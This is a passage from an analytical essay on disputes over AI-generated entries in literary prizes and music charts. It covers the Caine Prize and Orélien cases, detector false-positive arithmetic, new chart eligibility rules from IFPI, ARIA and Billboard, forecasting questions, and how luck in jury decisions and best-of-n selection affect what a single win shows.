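In October a Pangram result set off a similar dispute over the Caine Prize for African Writing. The winning story, "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, is about a family during an economic collapse. The journalist Vauhini Vara alleged in The Atlantic that the story might be AI-generated. Pangram had rated the entire text as AI except for some lines from another author's poem, according to the Associated Press report *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026). Kundizeza denied using AI and said he had drawn characters and the setting from his own life.

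A Ukrainian summary of Vara's article, 24 Канал's *Оповідання від штучного інтелекту виграло престижну літературну премію Caine Prize* (2026), adds that Pangram rated all 25 earlier winning stories and an older story by Kundizeza as human-written. Vara also noticed too many artificial metaphors and some stereotypes about life in Africa, and took these as signs of a language model.

The prize's trustees opened a review on October 11 and announced the result a month later. The Caine Prize's *Press* page describes interviews with the author, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator also analyzed the drafts' metadata, which includes when each file was created and how long it was edited. Kundizeza had worked from April to June 2025 and made four Word documents before the final submission, with up to 27 hours of writing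 and editing. The review "found no evidence that the story was produced using generative AI", so the award stands, and the trustees consider the matter closed.

Their wording is more guarded than the Foundation's. That caution suits the method, because metadata can show that someone pasted in a whole text but not what else the writer had on the screen.

The trustees also announced new rules for 2027. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software, describes them. Publishers submit the stories and must make an AI declaration for each one. AI-generated text is ineligible even if a person has edited or rewritten it, and so are AI-translated stories. Writers may use spelling and grammar tools. The organizers need a writer's consent to run a detector on a story. Shortlisted writers must also make their own declaration,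 and the prize has promised guidance for judges and a published process for handling future concerns.

These terms would exclude a rewritten draft like Takinouchi's. Read literally, they would also exclude Kudan's page and Jaenada's half sentence, if either author had used a model's wording in a story for the Caine Prize. A publisher's declaration is no more reliable than the publisher's knowledge of how the author worked. This was the problem in a dispute over a French-language novel that same autumn.

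### Thélyson Orélien

*C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, won the French Prix du Roman Fnac in 2026. According to Dancey-Downs, he was accused the same day of using AI to write it. The Goncourt then removed the book from its longlist. Orélien denied that AI had written any sentence of the novel, though he admitted plagiarism in earlier work.

On October 21, Orélien's Quebec publisher, Boréal, ended its relationship with him. It will not reprint the novel or publish other books by him. In its announcement, quoted in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), Boréal said new evidence indicated that AI was used in the writing process, although Orélien had repeatedly assured it that he had never used AI to create the novel. *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* (Bossa, 2026) reported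 the same day that he acknowledged using AI for research.

The new evidence was again metadata. An outside review had reportedly found traces of AI in the novel's working documents. But as Legouge (2026) points out in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, such traces do not show exactly what the AI did, and Yu notes that Boréal said it did not know how much AI had been used. The publisher's and the author's statements could both be true if "the writing process" includes research. In that case the novel might contain no AI wording and would rank below Jaenada's on the scale. The public evidence doesn't show whether this is the case or whether the original suspicion of massive use was right, which would put the novel near the top.

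Jaenada won the Goncourt two weeks later. Blick reports that some people on social media found it paradoxical for the prize to go to a writer who was open about using AI after dropping one who denied it. The two cases differ in scale, though, since Jaenada described using AI for ten words and the other writer was accused of using it for much of a book.

### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can miss AI text or wrongly flag human text. 24 Канал reports that Pangram's makers claim their detector wrongly flags only one human text in 24,000. The outlet adds that outside research also found very low rates, but it gives no figures.

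Even a low false positive rate matters when a contest has thousands of entries, because people wrote most of them. If a contest receives 7,000 entries (the Commonwealth prize received about 7,800 in 2026) and 5 percent are AI-generated, then 350 are by AI and 6,650 are by people. A detector that catches 95 percent of the AI entries will flag about 333 and miss about 17. The number of human entries it wrongly flags depends on its false positive rate.

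| | 1% of human texts wrongly flagged | 0.1% of human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI entries flagged | about 333 | about 333 |
| Human entries flagged | about 67 | about 7 |
| Share of flagged entries that are human | 17% | 2% |

At the 1 percent false-positive rate, if a contest disqualified every flagged entry, about one in six of the disqualified writers would not have used AI. Each entry starts with odds of 1 to 19 of being AI-generated, and a flag is 95 times as likely for an AI text as for a human one, so a flag raises the odds to 5 to 1. At the 0.1 percent rate, it raises them to 50 to 1.

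The answer also depends on how many entrants used AI, which no organizer knows in advance. If only 35 of the 7,000 entries were AI-generated, the detector would catch about 33 of them. At the 1 percent rate, it would also flag about 70 human stories, so about two thirds of the writers it flagged would not have used AI.

If the detector's false-positive rate is as low as Pangram's makers claim, it would wrongly flag one human entry in every three or four contests of this size, so a flag would be close to proof. The disagreement between Pangram and the two prizes therefore depends largely on whether that rate holds for literary short stories by writers from many countries.

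A detector's average error rate across many kinds of text can hide a much higher rate for one kind, and 24 Канал mentions researchers who say that nobody has studied the tools enough on authors of different backgrounds. O'Sullivan worries about human writers whose style overlaps with the models'. Global Voices also quotes the critic Lina Abushouk, who argues that the formula for "authentic" postcolonial fiction is so well established that a model can reproduce it convincingly. If she is right, the work of a person who follows the same formula may well look like a model's.

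The clean results on 25 earlier Caine winners are only weak evidence that the detector is reliable on stories of this type. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of such human stories would still pass 25 in a row 78 percent of the time. A test on 25 stories is far too small to distinguish an error rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 24,000.

The Commonwealth results, as Pangram's makers reported them, are stronger evidence. The makers tested winning stories back to 2012, and the detector flagged four, including Nazir's, all from 2025 and 2026. If these were random errors, at least one would very probably have fallen on a story from before ChatGPT, so something about the winning stories seems to have changed. Some winners may have used AI, but writers may also have picked up habits from the AI prose they read, or used software that tidies their sentences without thinking of it as AI. The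 pattern doesn't show who wrote any one story, and the Foundation, which examined the drafts, concluded that none of the 2026 winners had used AI to write their stories.

A detector's score doesn't show how much the AI contributed either, because it depends only on the wording. A writer who took the plot and characters from a model but wrote every sentence would probably pass, while one who wrote the whole story and then had a model polish the English might be flagged.

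People also change how they write when they know their work will be tested for AI. Global Voices describes a secondary school student in Trinidad who deliberately makes mistakes in her coursework, even though she loses marks for them, because her teachers' software treats perfect papers as AI-written. Entrants who want to hide their use of AI can do the same. A detector that catches 95 percent of unedited AI text will then catch a smaller share of their entries, which are the ones that matter most.

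Some organizers have acted on detectors anyway. In 2024 a poetry competition for migrant writers in Singapore recalled its list of eight winners after the organizers concluded that three of the winning entries were AI-generated. Yu notes that they relied partly on two online tools, Scribbr and QuillBot.

### What forecasters can count

Suppose someone had asked forecasters in 2025 whether a story written by AI would win an international literary prize by the end of 2026. Neither Nazir's win nor Kundizeza's counts if the question is resolved by the organizers' findings, but both count if a detector's score is enough. If the criterion is "credible reports", forecasters on each side can cite respectable publications, and whoever resolves the question will have to judge a story's authorship from news coverage.

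Prize rules make a clear Yes unlikely. Under the Caine Prize's new policy, a story is ineligible if the entrant admits that a model wrote it. An entrant who conceals this can win, but then nobody can confirm that an AI-written story won. If the truth comes out later, the organizers may change the result, sometimes leaving little trace of the original. Poetry.com replaced the winners of two monthly contests in 2024 because, it said, the poets had used AI assistance. Yu found that nobody can now reliably identify the removed poems or their writers.

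The confirmed cases are therefore a skewed sample. Authors can comfortably admit that AI wrote a page or half a sentence, but so small a contribution is weak evidence of what the model can do. An experiment like Shen's needs an insider, and the contest that provided one gave prizes to a large share of its entrants. The other way to confirm the AI's role is through a contest that invites AI entries, such as France's new Prix Pascal de Littérature IA. Dancey-Downs reports that its entrants must submit their prompts to show that a machine did the writing. The AI's authorship of a winning story would be easy to confirm there, but the win would not show how the story compares with the best human work.

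A year without a confirmed AI win is therefore also almost no evidence that models can't write prizewinning stories. Suppose that, if they can, there is a 50 percent chance each year that a model's story wins a major prize under a human name, and that one in ten such wins is ever discovered. The chance of a confirmed win is then 5 percent. A year without one has a probability of 95 percent if models have the ability and 100 percent if they lack it, so someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that models have the ability should lower that to just under 49 percent.

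An admission may also come long after a question has closed. If a prizewinner from 2026 says in 2031 that a model wrote the story, the question will already have resolved as No, and the site will have scored its forecasters on that answer. Without an admission or new documents, nobody can tell whether the answer was right.

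## How contests and charts change their rules when AI entries succeed

When an AI work does well in a contest or on a chart, the organizers often change the rules afterward. The Colorado State Fair did so within a year of Jason Allen's ribbon. Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would become chess champion made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing. Without a similar exception, anyone forecasting whether an AI work will succeed has to predict what rule makers will do as well as what models can do.

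Organizers can exclude AI work, require that people contribute some share of it, or give it a separate competition. The music business has tried all three since late 2025. Because charts come out every week, the effect on the record of results is easier to see there than in an annual prize.

### From one country song to a worldwide standard

In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated song by a virtual artist called Breaking Rust, was No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. The chart ranks paid downloads in a single genre, and few people still pay for downloads. AI Musicpreneur, a trade blog, estimated that the song reached No. 1 with roughly 3,000 sales. About a thousand are enough to appear on the chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). At around a dollar a download, one buyer could have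 put the song at No. 1. Semancik (2025), in *Your new favorite band may be AI*, called topping this chart less remarkable than a place on the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart.

An AI song apparently earned a place on the Hot 100 in November but was kept off the chart. On November 20, the music blog DJROBBLOG ran the headline "Billboard just blocked the first-ever AI song from the Hot 100". Anyone who checked only the published chart that week would have concluded that no AI song had come close to making it.

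On July 29, 2026, Universal, Sony, Warner and eight smaller record companies proposed six general criteria for chart eligibility, which Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* gives in full. A recording made with generative AI "must not be included in official charts where there is reason to believe" that it fails any of them. The AI service must be "properly authorised and lawful". The recording must be "substantially human made" and raise no concerns about manipulated streams. It must comply with the law, including copyright and personality rights, and its release must not breach the AI service's terms. Streaming platforms must also tell listeners about the AI use where a law or an industry standard requires it.

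Only one of the six is about how much people contributed. A recording with a great deal of human work in it could still fail because of the program its makers used. Suno, one of the best-known music generators, had settled with Warner by then, but Universal and Sony were still suing it for copyright infringement. Whether a song made with Suno passes may therefore depend on how those cases end, so forecasting AI songs on the charts partly involves predicting the outcome of copyright litigation.

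The next day IFPI (2026), which represents the recording industry worldwide, announced that it was adopting the criteria. It applied them to the charts it manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and began working with national groups on more than 20 other charts, including those in Germany and South Korea. Neither list includes the American or British charts.

It is hard to say how much of this Breaking Rust caused. ArtistDirect presented the proposal as a result of that case, but the companies' statement was about streaming fraud and models trained on music without permission.

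### The Australian rule

In Australia, a rule change is more closely linked to an AI success. Josh Fawaz, a DJ and producer from Queensland, released a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" that peaked at No. 2 on the country's chart of Australian singles in May 2026. He later updated the credits to disclose that AI had generated the vocals and drums. Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework* reports that the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), which runs the charts, introduced new requirements after scrutiny of the track and has since said that the track does not meet them.

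ARIA (2026) announced on August 25 that its revised code of practice would exclude recordings that "are not substantially human created", starting with the chart dated August 31. This includes any recording in which AI generates "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements".

According to ARIA's answers to common questions (2026), a track is ineligible if AI performs the lead vocal or a key instrument, even if humans mix, master and edit it. A recording of a person singing over AI backing vocals is eligible, as is one with an AI drum machine or AI mastering. ARIA left out the test of whether the AI service is authorized, because licensing between record companies and AI companies is still developing. The ARIA awards had adopted that test in June, along with a rule that AI "cannot be the sole or central element" of an entry, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks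 AI-generated recordings from Australia's official charts*.

These examples are all about the performance. Five days before ARIA's announcement, Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) objected that the industry's new rules and labels cover AI recordings but ignore AI-assisted songwriting. A singer could perform words and a melody that came entirely from a model, and the recording would sound as human as any other. ARIA seems to have anticipated this, since PBS's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* quotes a condition that "humans wrote the song", but nobody can tell by listening whether a song meets that condition.

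ARIA relies mainly on the people who submit releases, who must now declare any use of generative AI. If someone raises a credible concern, ARIA asks the rights holder for more information. Like the Caine Prize's new policy, the rule mainly removes AI songs whose makers are honest about using AI.

Further provisions make the chart harder to use as a record of what AI has done. ARIA will not publish a list of the recordings it excludes, so outsiders can't tell whether an AI song would have reached the top ten. It can also correct old charts from August 31 onward, moving positions and asking for the return of No. 1 awards, so a question that resolved as Yes on a Friday could have the wrong answer by the following month. If the makers of an excluded track replace the AI parts with human performances, ARIA treats the result as a new recording. If that recording does well, nobody will count it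 as an AI success, even if people like it for a tune that a model wrote.

### A No. 1 in Seoul

A South Korean hit from the same autumn shows how much an AI-assisted song's chart success depends on the chart's rules. "The Adult I Dreamed Of" is a rock ballad by MEOMURU, a project of the production team Glorywave. *AI music tops local chart* (Pyo, 2026) reports that the producers wrote the lyrics, used Suno to generate the melody, arrangement and vocals, and then refined the output. The song came out in June and spread as background music in short videos. On November 13 it reached No. 1 on the Top 100 of Melon, the country's largest streaming service. The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026) reports that it stayed there for three days in a row against new releases by idol groups with organized fans.

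On November 29 the song won the weekly television chart show *Inkigayo*. *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate* (Pyo, 2026) describes this as the first win for an AI-made track on a Korean music show. The song scored 4,997 points, 4,883 of them from digital music. It got none for album sales, social media or live voting, where a nonexistent singer is at a disadvantage. The win therefore came almost entirely from people playing the song, which makes it much better evidence than 3,000 downloads that an AI-voiced recording can please a mass audience. But it isn't evidence that Suno could have done this without two experienced producers.

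Melon and two other Korean services reject tracks made solely from prompts but do not flag AI-assisted ones. They accepted this song, which became a historic No. 1. In Australia, its AI lead vocal alone would have made it ineligible for the chart. The recording and the model are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the rules.

*Inkigayo*, the Korean music show, may change its rules. In *“Inkigayo” Responds To Controversy Over AI Project MEOMURU’s Win*, MLim (2026) quotes the show's producers as saying on December 1 that they cannot selectively exclude tracks but will "consider reasonable standards". A new rule could disadvantage AI entries without mentioning AI. Digital music makes up half of the total score, and giving more weight to live voting would make it harder for any song without a fan club to win.

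### Billboard's position

In the United States, AI songs can still chart, with a label (Stereogum, *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts*, 2026). *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW*, an article by Saving Country Music, had set out three options for Billboard: bar AI songs, put them on separate charts, or disclose which ones they are. On August 25, the day of the Australian announcement, Billboard chose disclosure and promised to identify the songs on its charts that use AI. It did not adopt any rule on eligibility.

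Labels for AI music will be incomplete. Luminate (2026), which supplies Billboard's data, said its "AI Generated" tag would go to fully AI-created tracks and that customers would not see it until later in the year. The company has not screened its whole database, so an untagged song may still be AI-made.

"Rubberz," a song by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached No. 58 on the Hot 100 in the summer of 2026. He and his producer denied that it was AI-generated. Another producer, Medasin, then posted videos in which he reproduced the vocal style with a program called Treblo. He also pointed out that the filename of one of the song's audio snippets contained Treblo's former name. Fenix Flexin responded by publishing the song's separate instrument and vocal tracks, but Medasin showed that software can split any finished recording into such tracks.

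Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) reports that Treblo's makers released a tool that recognizes their program's output, with a stated false positive rate below 1 in 10,000. The tool rated "Rubberz" "Very likely Treblo", and a co-founder said that someone "appears to have used our model". Few AI songs will ever have evidence this strong, because it depended on a rival producer's investigation and on a company that was pleased to be associated with a hit.

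### Film awards and competitions for AI work

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences also limits acting awards to performances by humans and requires eligible screenplays to have a human author, under its rules for the 99th Oscars. A model's script could therefore win only if its producers hid its origin, and then nobody would credit the award to AI.

Other organizers have welcomed AI. A student competition at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was open to AI work in 2024. France's Prix Pascal followed in 2026 and requires entrants to submit their prompts. The Sonic Intelligence Academy announced two weekly charts to start on January 30, 2026, one for AI songs and one for AI covers. AI Musicpreneur reports that the chart rules require disclosure of how a song was made and ban cloned voices of real public figures.

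If only AI songs can enter a chart, an AI song will be No. 1 every week, however good or bad the models are, so its rank is no evidence of how AI compares with human musicians. The chart can still show which AI songs people prefer. If it included play counts, it could also show whether the audience was growing.

### Why organizers do this

Most prizes exist to reward people, and their founders did not set out to measure the progress of software. A literary prize gives a writer money and readers, which are of no use to a model. The Oscars can reasonably exclude synthetic actors, just as a marathon excludes bicycles. Organizers have no duty to keep their results suitable for forecasting.

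Victoria Oakley, IFPI's chief executive, applied the same reasoning to charts, which she said "celebrate human artistry and endeavour". ARIA argues that Australian artists already compete in the most crowded market in history, and that losing a chart place to an AI recording matters to them.

Fraud is a stronger reason for charts to change their rules, because removing fake plays makes a chart more accurate, whoever made the songs. The French streaming service Deezer said that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026. These drew between 1 and 3 percent of its streams, and it had found that up to 85 percent of the streams on such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share still held, real listening to AI tracks would be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

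Excluding songs that people actually play is harder to defend on those grounds. ARIA's code still defines the charts' purpose as "to accurately report on music consumption in Australia". In its answers to questions, ARIA instead says that the charts celebrate and record the consumption of "human music", and that streams and sales will still determine positions. It is reasonable to publish a chart of human music, but since August it has differed from a chart of what Australians listen to.

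The companies that proposed the criteria also sell recordings by people, which compete with AI tracks. Their reasons may still be sincere, but the pressure for stricter rules is likely to grow as AI music improves and takes more of the audience, so eligibility will tend to fall as capability rises.

### An AI song in the top 20

In early August 2026, 911 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 26 percent chance that an AI-created song would reach the top 20 of the Hot 100 before 2027 (*Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20*). That estimate had moved by 4 points within a week.

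A chart position is easy to check, but "AI-created" is hard to interpret, as "written by" was in the bestseller question. When Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, announced a forecasting contest that included the question, one reader asked whether it covered a human composition with an AI singer, or AI lyrics that people had edited and set to music. The reader's estimates ran "from like 80% to 5%" depending on the answer. Another reader pointed out that the resolution criteria were on the question's page. Someone who forecasts from the title alone could be off by a factor of sixteen by misreading "AI-created", even if they judge the models' abilities correctly.

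Improve the News' *Will an AI-Generated Song Chart on the Billboard Hot 100 Before 2027?* collects odds on related events from other sites. In mid-May, the prediction market Kalshi gave a 45 percent chance that an AI-generated song would appear anywhere on the Hot 100 that year. On June 1, the prediction market Manifold gave a 13 percent chance that one would reach No. 1 before 2027. The three figures are in the right order, since a No. 1 song is also in the top 20. But 13 percent is half the 26 percent forecast for the top 20, and far fewer than half of the songs that enter the top 20 reach No. 1. The forecasts were made a couple of months apart, which may explain part of the mismatch. The sites may also have defined an AI song differently.

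The Metaculus page lists news that forecasters thought relevant, and much of it has nothing to do with the quality of the music. The blocked song of November 2025 and YouTube's announcement a month later that it would withdraw its data from Billboard's charts both make the forecast event less likely. Without YouTube's data, a chart can miss a large audience. According to a Bloomberg column in the Miami Herald, the rapper YoungBoy Never Broke Again was one of the biggest stars on YouTube while the album chart, which did not yet count video streams, showed him as a newcomer.

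The list also mentions AI songs that reached the middle of the Hot 100 in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with a November 2025 headline about the first AI song being blocked, or with Stereogum's description of "Rubberz" as the first to get on the chart. Presumably people were again using different definitions.

### Five factors

The chain of steps between Allen's software and his ribbon can be written as a product:

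P(event) = capability × entry × eligibility × identification × selection

Each factor is the probability that one condition is met, given that the earlier ones were. The table applies the formula to a chart, using invented numbers for a year before a rule change and a year after it.

| Factor | What has to happen | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models can produce a good enough song | 0.5 | 0.95 |
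| Entry | Somebody makes one and releases it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Eligibility | The chart's rules let it count | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Identification | People can establish that AI made it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Selection | Enough listeners choose it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Event | All of the above | 4.1% | 2.6% |

The milestone has become less likely even though the models' capability rose by a factor of 1.9. Any fall in eligibility below 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.47, is enough to outweigh that gain. After the rule change, even perfect models would raise the chance only to 2.7 percent.

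Somebody who didn't know about the new rule would wrongly conclude that capability had fallen. With the other factors unchanged, it would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.32 to explain the drop from 4.1 to 2.6 percent.

The same arithmetic suggests how much the Metaculus forecast depended on rules. "Rubberz" had already reached No. 58 by August, so suppose a forecaster put capability at 0.95 and eligibility at 0.9, and arrived at 26 percent overall. Even if advances in music models had made capability certain, the forecast would have risen by less than 2 points, to just over 27 percent. If Billboard had announced that it was adopting the IFPI criteria and eligibility had dropped to 0.3, the forecast would have fallen by 17 points, to about 9 percent.

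The factors also affect each other. Under Billboard's policy, a song can be both eligible and known to be AI-generated. Under ARIA's, establishing that AI generated a song makes it ineligible, so an eligible song has almost no chance of being identified as AI-generated. The product of the factors is then close to zero too, however good the models are. A forecaster would learn almost nothing about capability from a question about an AI-generated No. 1 in Australia, but could still learn something from the same question about the Hot 100, at least until Billboard changes its rule.

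## Chance and selection in jury decisions, and how much one win proves

A jury's verdict depends partly on luck, because a different jury, or the same one on another day, might have chosen another winner. A win also depends on how many works people made, threw away and entered before one succeeded. Both factors affect how much a win by an AI work should change anyone's view of the models.

### How often juries agree

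Wine judges can be tested for consistency by giving them the same wine several times, but a literary juror would recognize a repeated novel. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. About 10 percent of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold.

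Hodgson owned a small winery, and his wines had won at some contests and got nothing at others. In a second study, he compared results across contests. The Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow* reports that among wines that had entered five contests and won at least one gold, about 75 percent had won nothing in at least one of the others. This figure makes the results look more inconsistent than they are, because a wine with a 70 percent chance of an award at each of the other four contests would still miss out at least once 76 percent of the time.

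Hodgson's repeat tastings probably exaggerate how inconsistent a single literary juror is. A wine judge tastes many wines in a sitting and has little to go on but taste, while a juror can reread a story and argue about it with colleagues. But the repeat tastings only measure how much each judge's own scores vary, and differences between people are likely to be larger for novels than for wine.

Judging research papers is closer to judging stories, since reviewers have to read long texts and discuss them. In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, describe the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43. Each committee accepted about 44 papers, so each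 rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If both had chosen that many papers at random, they would have agreed to accept about 11, half the actual number.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23 percent of them, and that a second committee would again have changed about half of the accepted list. Two literary juries would probably agree on a winner less often, because they have no reason to reject a story that is as firm as a faulty proof in a paper. A literary prize must also choose one story from hundreds or thousands, whereas these committees accepted roughly a quarter of the papers.

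Details that have nothing to do with quality can sway a jury too. In *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (2003), Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied 11 rounds of the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels. A random draw sets the order in which the twelve finalists play over six evenings, yet pianists who played later in the week tended to rank higher, and those who played first tended to do badly. Story judges can go back to an earlier entry, so order probably matters less to them. But the finalists were close in ability, as shortlisted stories usually are in quality, and small accidents can decide the winner when entries are that close.

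Ginsburgh and van Ours also used the random order to study the pianists' careers. A high rank led to more recordings and better opinions from critics, even when it came from a lucky place in the order. A winner's later success is weak evidence that the jury chose well, because the prize helps produce that success.

Charts and readers' votes involve another kind of luck, because people are influenced by what others choose. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were split into eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. All eight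 worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits in each.

In a 2007 article about the experiment, Watts wrote that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among listeners who saw no download counts, but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in those listeners' top five had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five in a given world. Music Lab is weak evidence about juries that vote in private, but it applies fairly directly to an AI song on a streaming chart, where a few early plays in popular videos can make a large difference.

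In three of these studies, people were better at rejecting than at choosing. Hodgson's judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. In Music Lab, the best songs seldom did poorly and the worst seldom did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. An AI work that wins a serious prize has therefore very probably met a decent standard, but it is much less certain to have been better than the works it beat.

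### Picking one output out of many

Best-of-n selection means making n outputs and submitting only the one a person likes best. Jason Allen did something close to this when he chose three pictures from 900. The gain from selection is easy to calculate if output quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and each output is independent of the others. The standard deviation measures how widely the quality of the outputs spreads around the average.

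The best of 10 outputs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Most of the benefit comes from the first 100 attempts, and the next 900 add only about 0.7 standard deviations.

If two models' stories vary equally in quality but one model's are better on average by a standard deviation, the best of 100 stories from the weaker model will be about as good as the best of 10 from the stronger one. A jury that sees only those two stories can't tell which model is better. It would need to know how many stories each entrant rejected, and contest organizers rarely ask.

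These figures assume that the person choosing has the same taste as the jury. If that person's ratings and the jury's correlate at only 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the expected gain in the jury's rating is half as large.

| Outputs tried | Expected best, by the chooser's taste | The same output, by the jury's taste |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

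Selecting fiction also takes far longer than selecting pictures. A person can glance at 900 images in an afternoon, but reading 1,000 stories of 3,000 words each would take about 200 hours at 250 words a minute. Selection helps less when a model writes much the same story every time, because the standard deviation in quality is small.

Kamome Ashizawa came close to trying this in Japan. According to Yu, Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and one of them won a Hoshi prize in 2022. Ashizawa wrote most of that story, with a little help from AI, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated. With the models of that time, quantity evidently did not make up for low average quality.

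Human writers also throw away drafts and send in their best story, so selection is no reason to disqualify an AI win. But the chosen work shows roughly the best the model can produce, along with the taste of the person who chose it. The same model's first try at another story is likely to be much closer to its average.

### Many entries and many contests

Selection happens again when large numbers of people enter AI works. If each entry has a probability p of winning and the entries succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one win among n entries is

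1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 entries each have a 1 percent chance of winning, the chance of at least one win is 63 percent. Fewer entries are needed when awards are plentiful. In the Jiangsu contest where Shen Yang shared a second prize, 90 of roughly 200 entries received awards, so two average entries would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one award.

Asia Business Daily reports that a science fiction contest run by the Japanese publisher Hayakawa received 1,012 entries in 2026, compared with the usual 400 or so (김, 2026, *AI가 쓴 소설 쏟아져"⋯日 신인문학상 '존폐 위기'*). Entries to two other Japanese contests also rose, by 60 percent for mystery and 40 percent for light novels. Someone at Hayakawa estimated that two or three in ten of the science fiction entries involved generative AI, but had no way to check. That would be 200 to 300 stories, less than half of the increase of about 600, so either the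 estimate is low or something else also attracted entrants.

Suppose 250 of the Hayakawa entries were AI-generated and each had a tenth of an average entry's chance of winning, or about 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one would win is 2.5 percent. Across 50 such contests, the chance of at least one AI win is 71 percent. A year with that many contests would probably produce a headline about an AI winner, even though each AI entry was very unlikely to win.

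The formula overstates the chance if AI entries resemble one another. Stories from the same model may share habits that a jury dislikes, and a jury that rejects one story for such a habit will probably reject the rest. But juries can disagree about those habits, in which case entering many contests still raises the chance of a win.

Well-known authors can't read thousands of entries, so other people remove most of them first. 김 explains that in Japan, critics, newer writers and editors usually handle one to three rounds before the famous judges see any entries. A winner has to get past several sets of readers, and chance plays a part each time.

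A contest could also use a model for the early reading. The blog post *Like sunrise over a sink*, written during the dispute over Jamir Nazir's story, asks whether the Commonwealth prize had used AI to sift its 7,000-odd submissions. It cites research on hiring in which models preferred their own writing to human alternatives 67 to 82 percent of the time. The blogger had no evidence that the prize used AI this way, and the Foundation's objection to feeding unpublished stories into detectors makes it unlikely. But if a contest did screen entries with a model, AI entries might reach the final jury more often for reasons unrelated to how people respond to them.

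### The 2026 Hoshi award

The Hoshi award, which the Japanese newspaper Nikkei runs for very short science fiction, is unusually helpful here because it has accepted entries by AI since it began in 2013 and publishes some numbers. Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026) announced the winners of the 13th round. The organizers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries as partly created by AI, up from 93 of 1,657 the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division, including the grand prize winner, had used AI in the creative process.

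The 491 AI entries made up 23.3 percent of the total. If using AI made no difference to an entry's chances, each winner would have had a 23.3 percent chance of being one of them. The probability of three or more such winners out of four would be

4 × 0.233³ × 0.767 + 0.233⁴ ≈ 0.042

or about 4 percent. A result that unusual looks like a sign that AI helped.

The calculation depends heavily on how one story is classified. Shamizui apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease in the grand prize winner, "Genome Tower." If that story counts as human work, two of the four winners used AI. That result would be unremarkable, since two or more would occur by chance about 23 percent of the time.

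But moving only that story slightly biases the comparison against AI. Some of the other 491 entrants must also have used AI only for minor tasks, so their entries should move too. If a third of them did, AI entries would make up 15.5 percent of the total, and two or more AI winners would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. Nobody outside the award knows the real proportion.

The counts also cover different groups, since the total of 2,107 includes a junior division and the three AI-using winners were all in the general division. Nikkei's announcement does not break down the 491 AI entries by division. Nikkei's *トピックス* (2026) lists 2,395 general and 330 junior entries for the following round. In the same proportions, the 13th round would have had about 1,850 general entries. If all 491 AI entries were in the general division, they would make up 26.5 percent of it. Three or more AI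 winners would then occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, and two or more about 29 percent. If juniors used AI as often as adults, the original figures need no adjustment.

Undeclared use matters more. Winners face questions from reporters and other writers, whereas unsuccessful entrants can stay silent without consequence. If 40 percent of entrants had used AI, whether or not they declared it, at least three of four winners would be AI users by chance 18 percent of the time.

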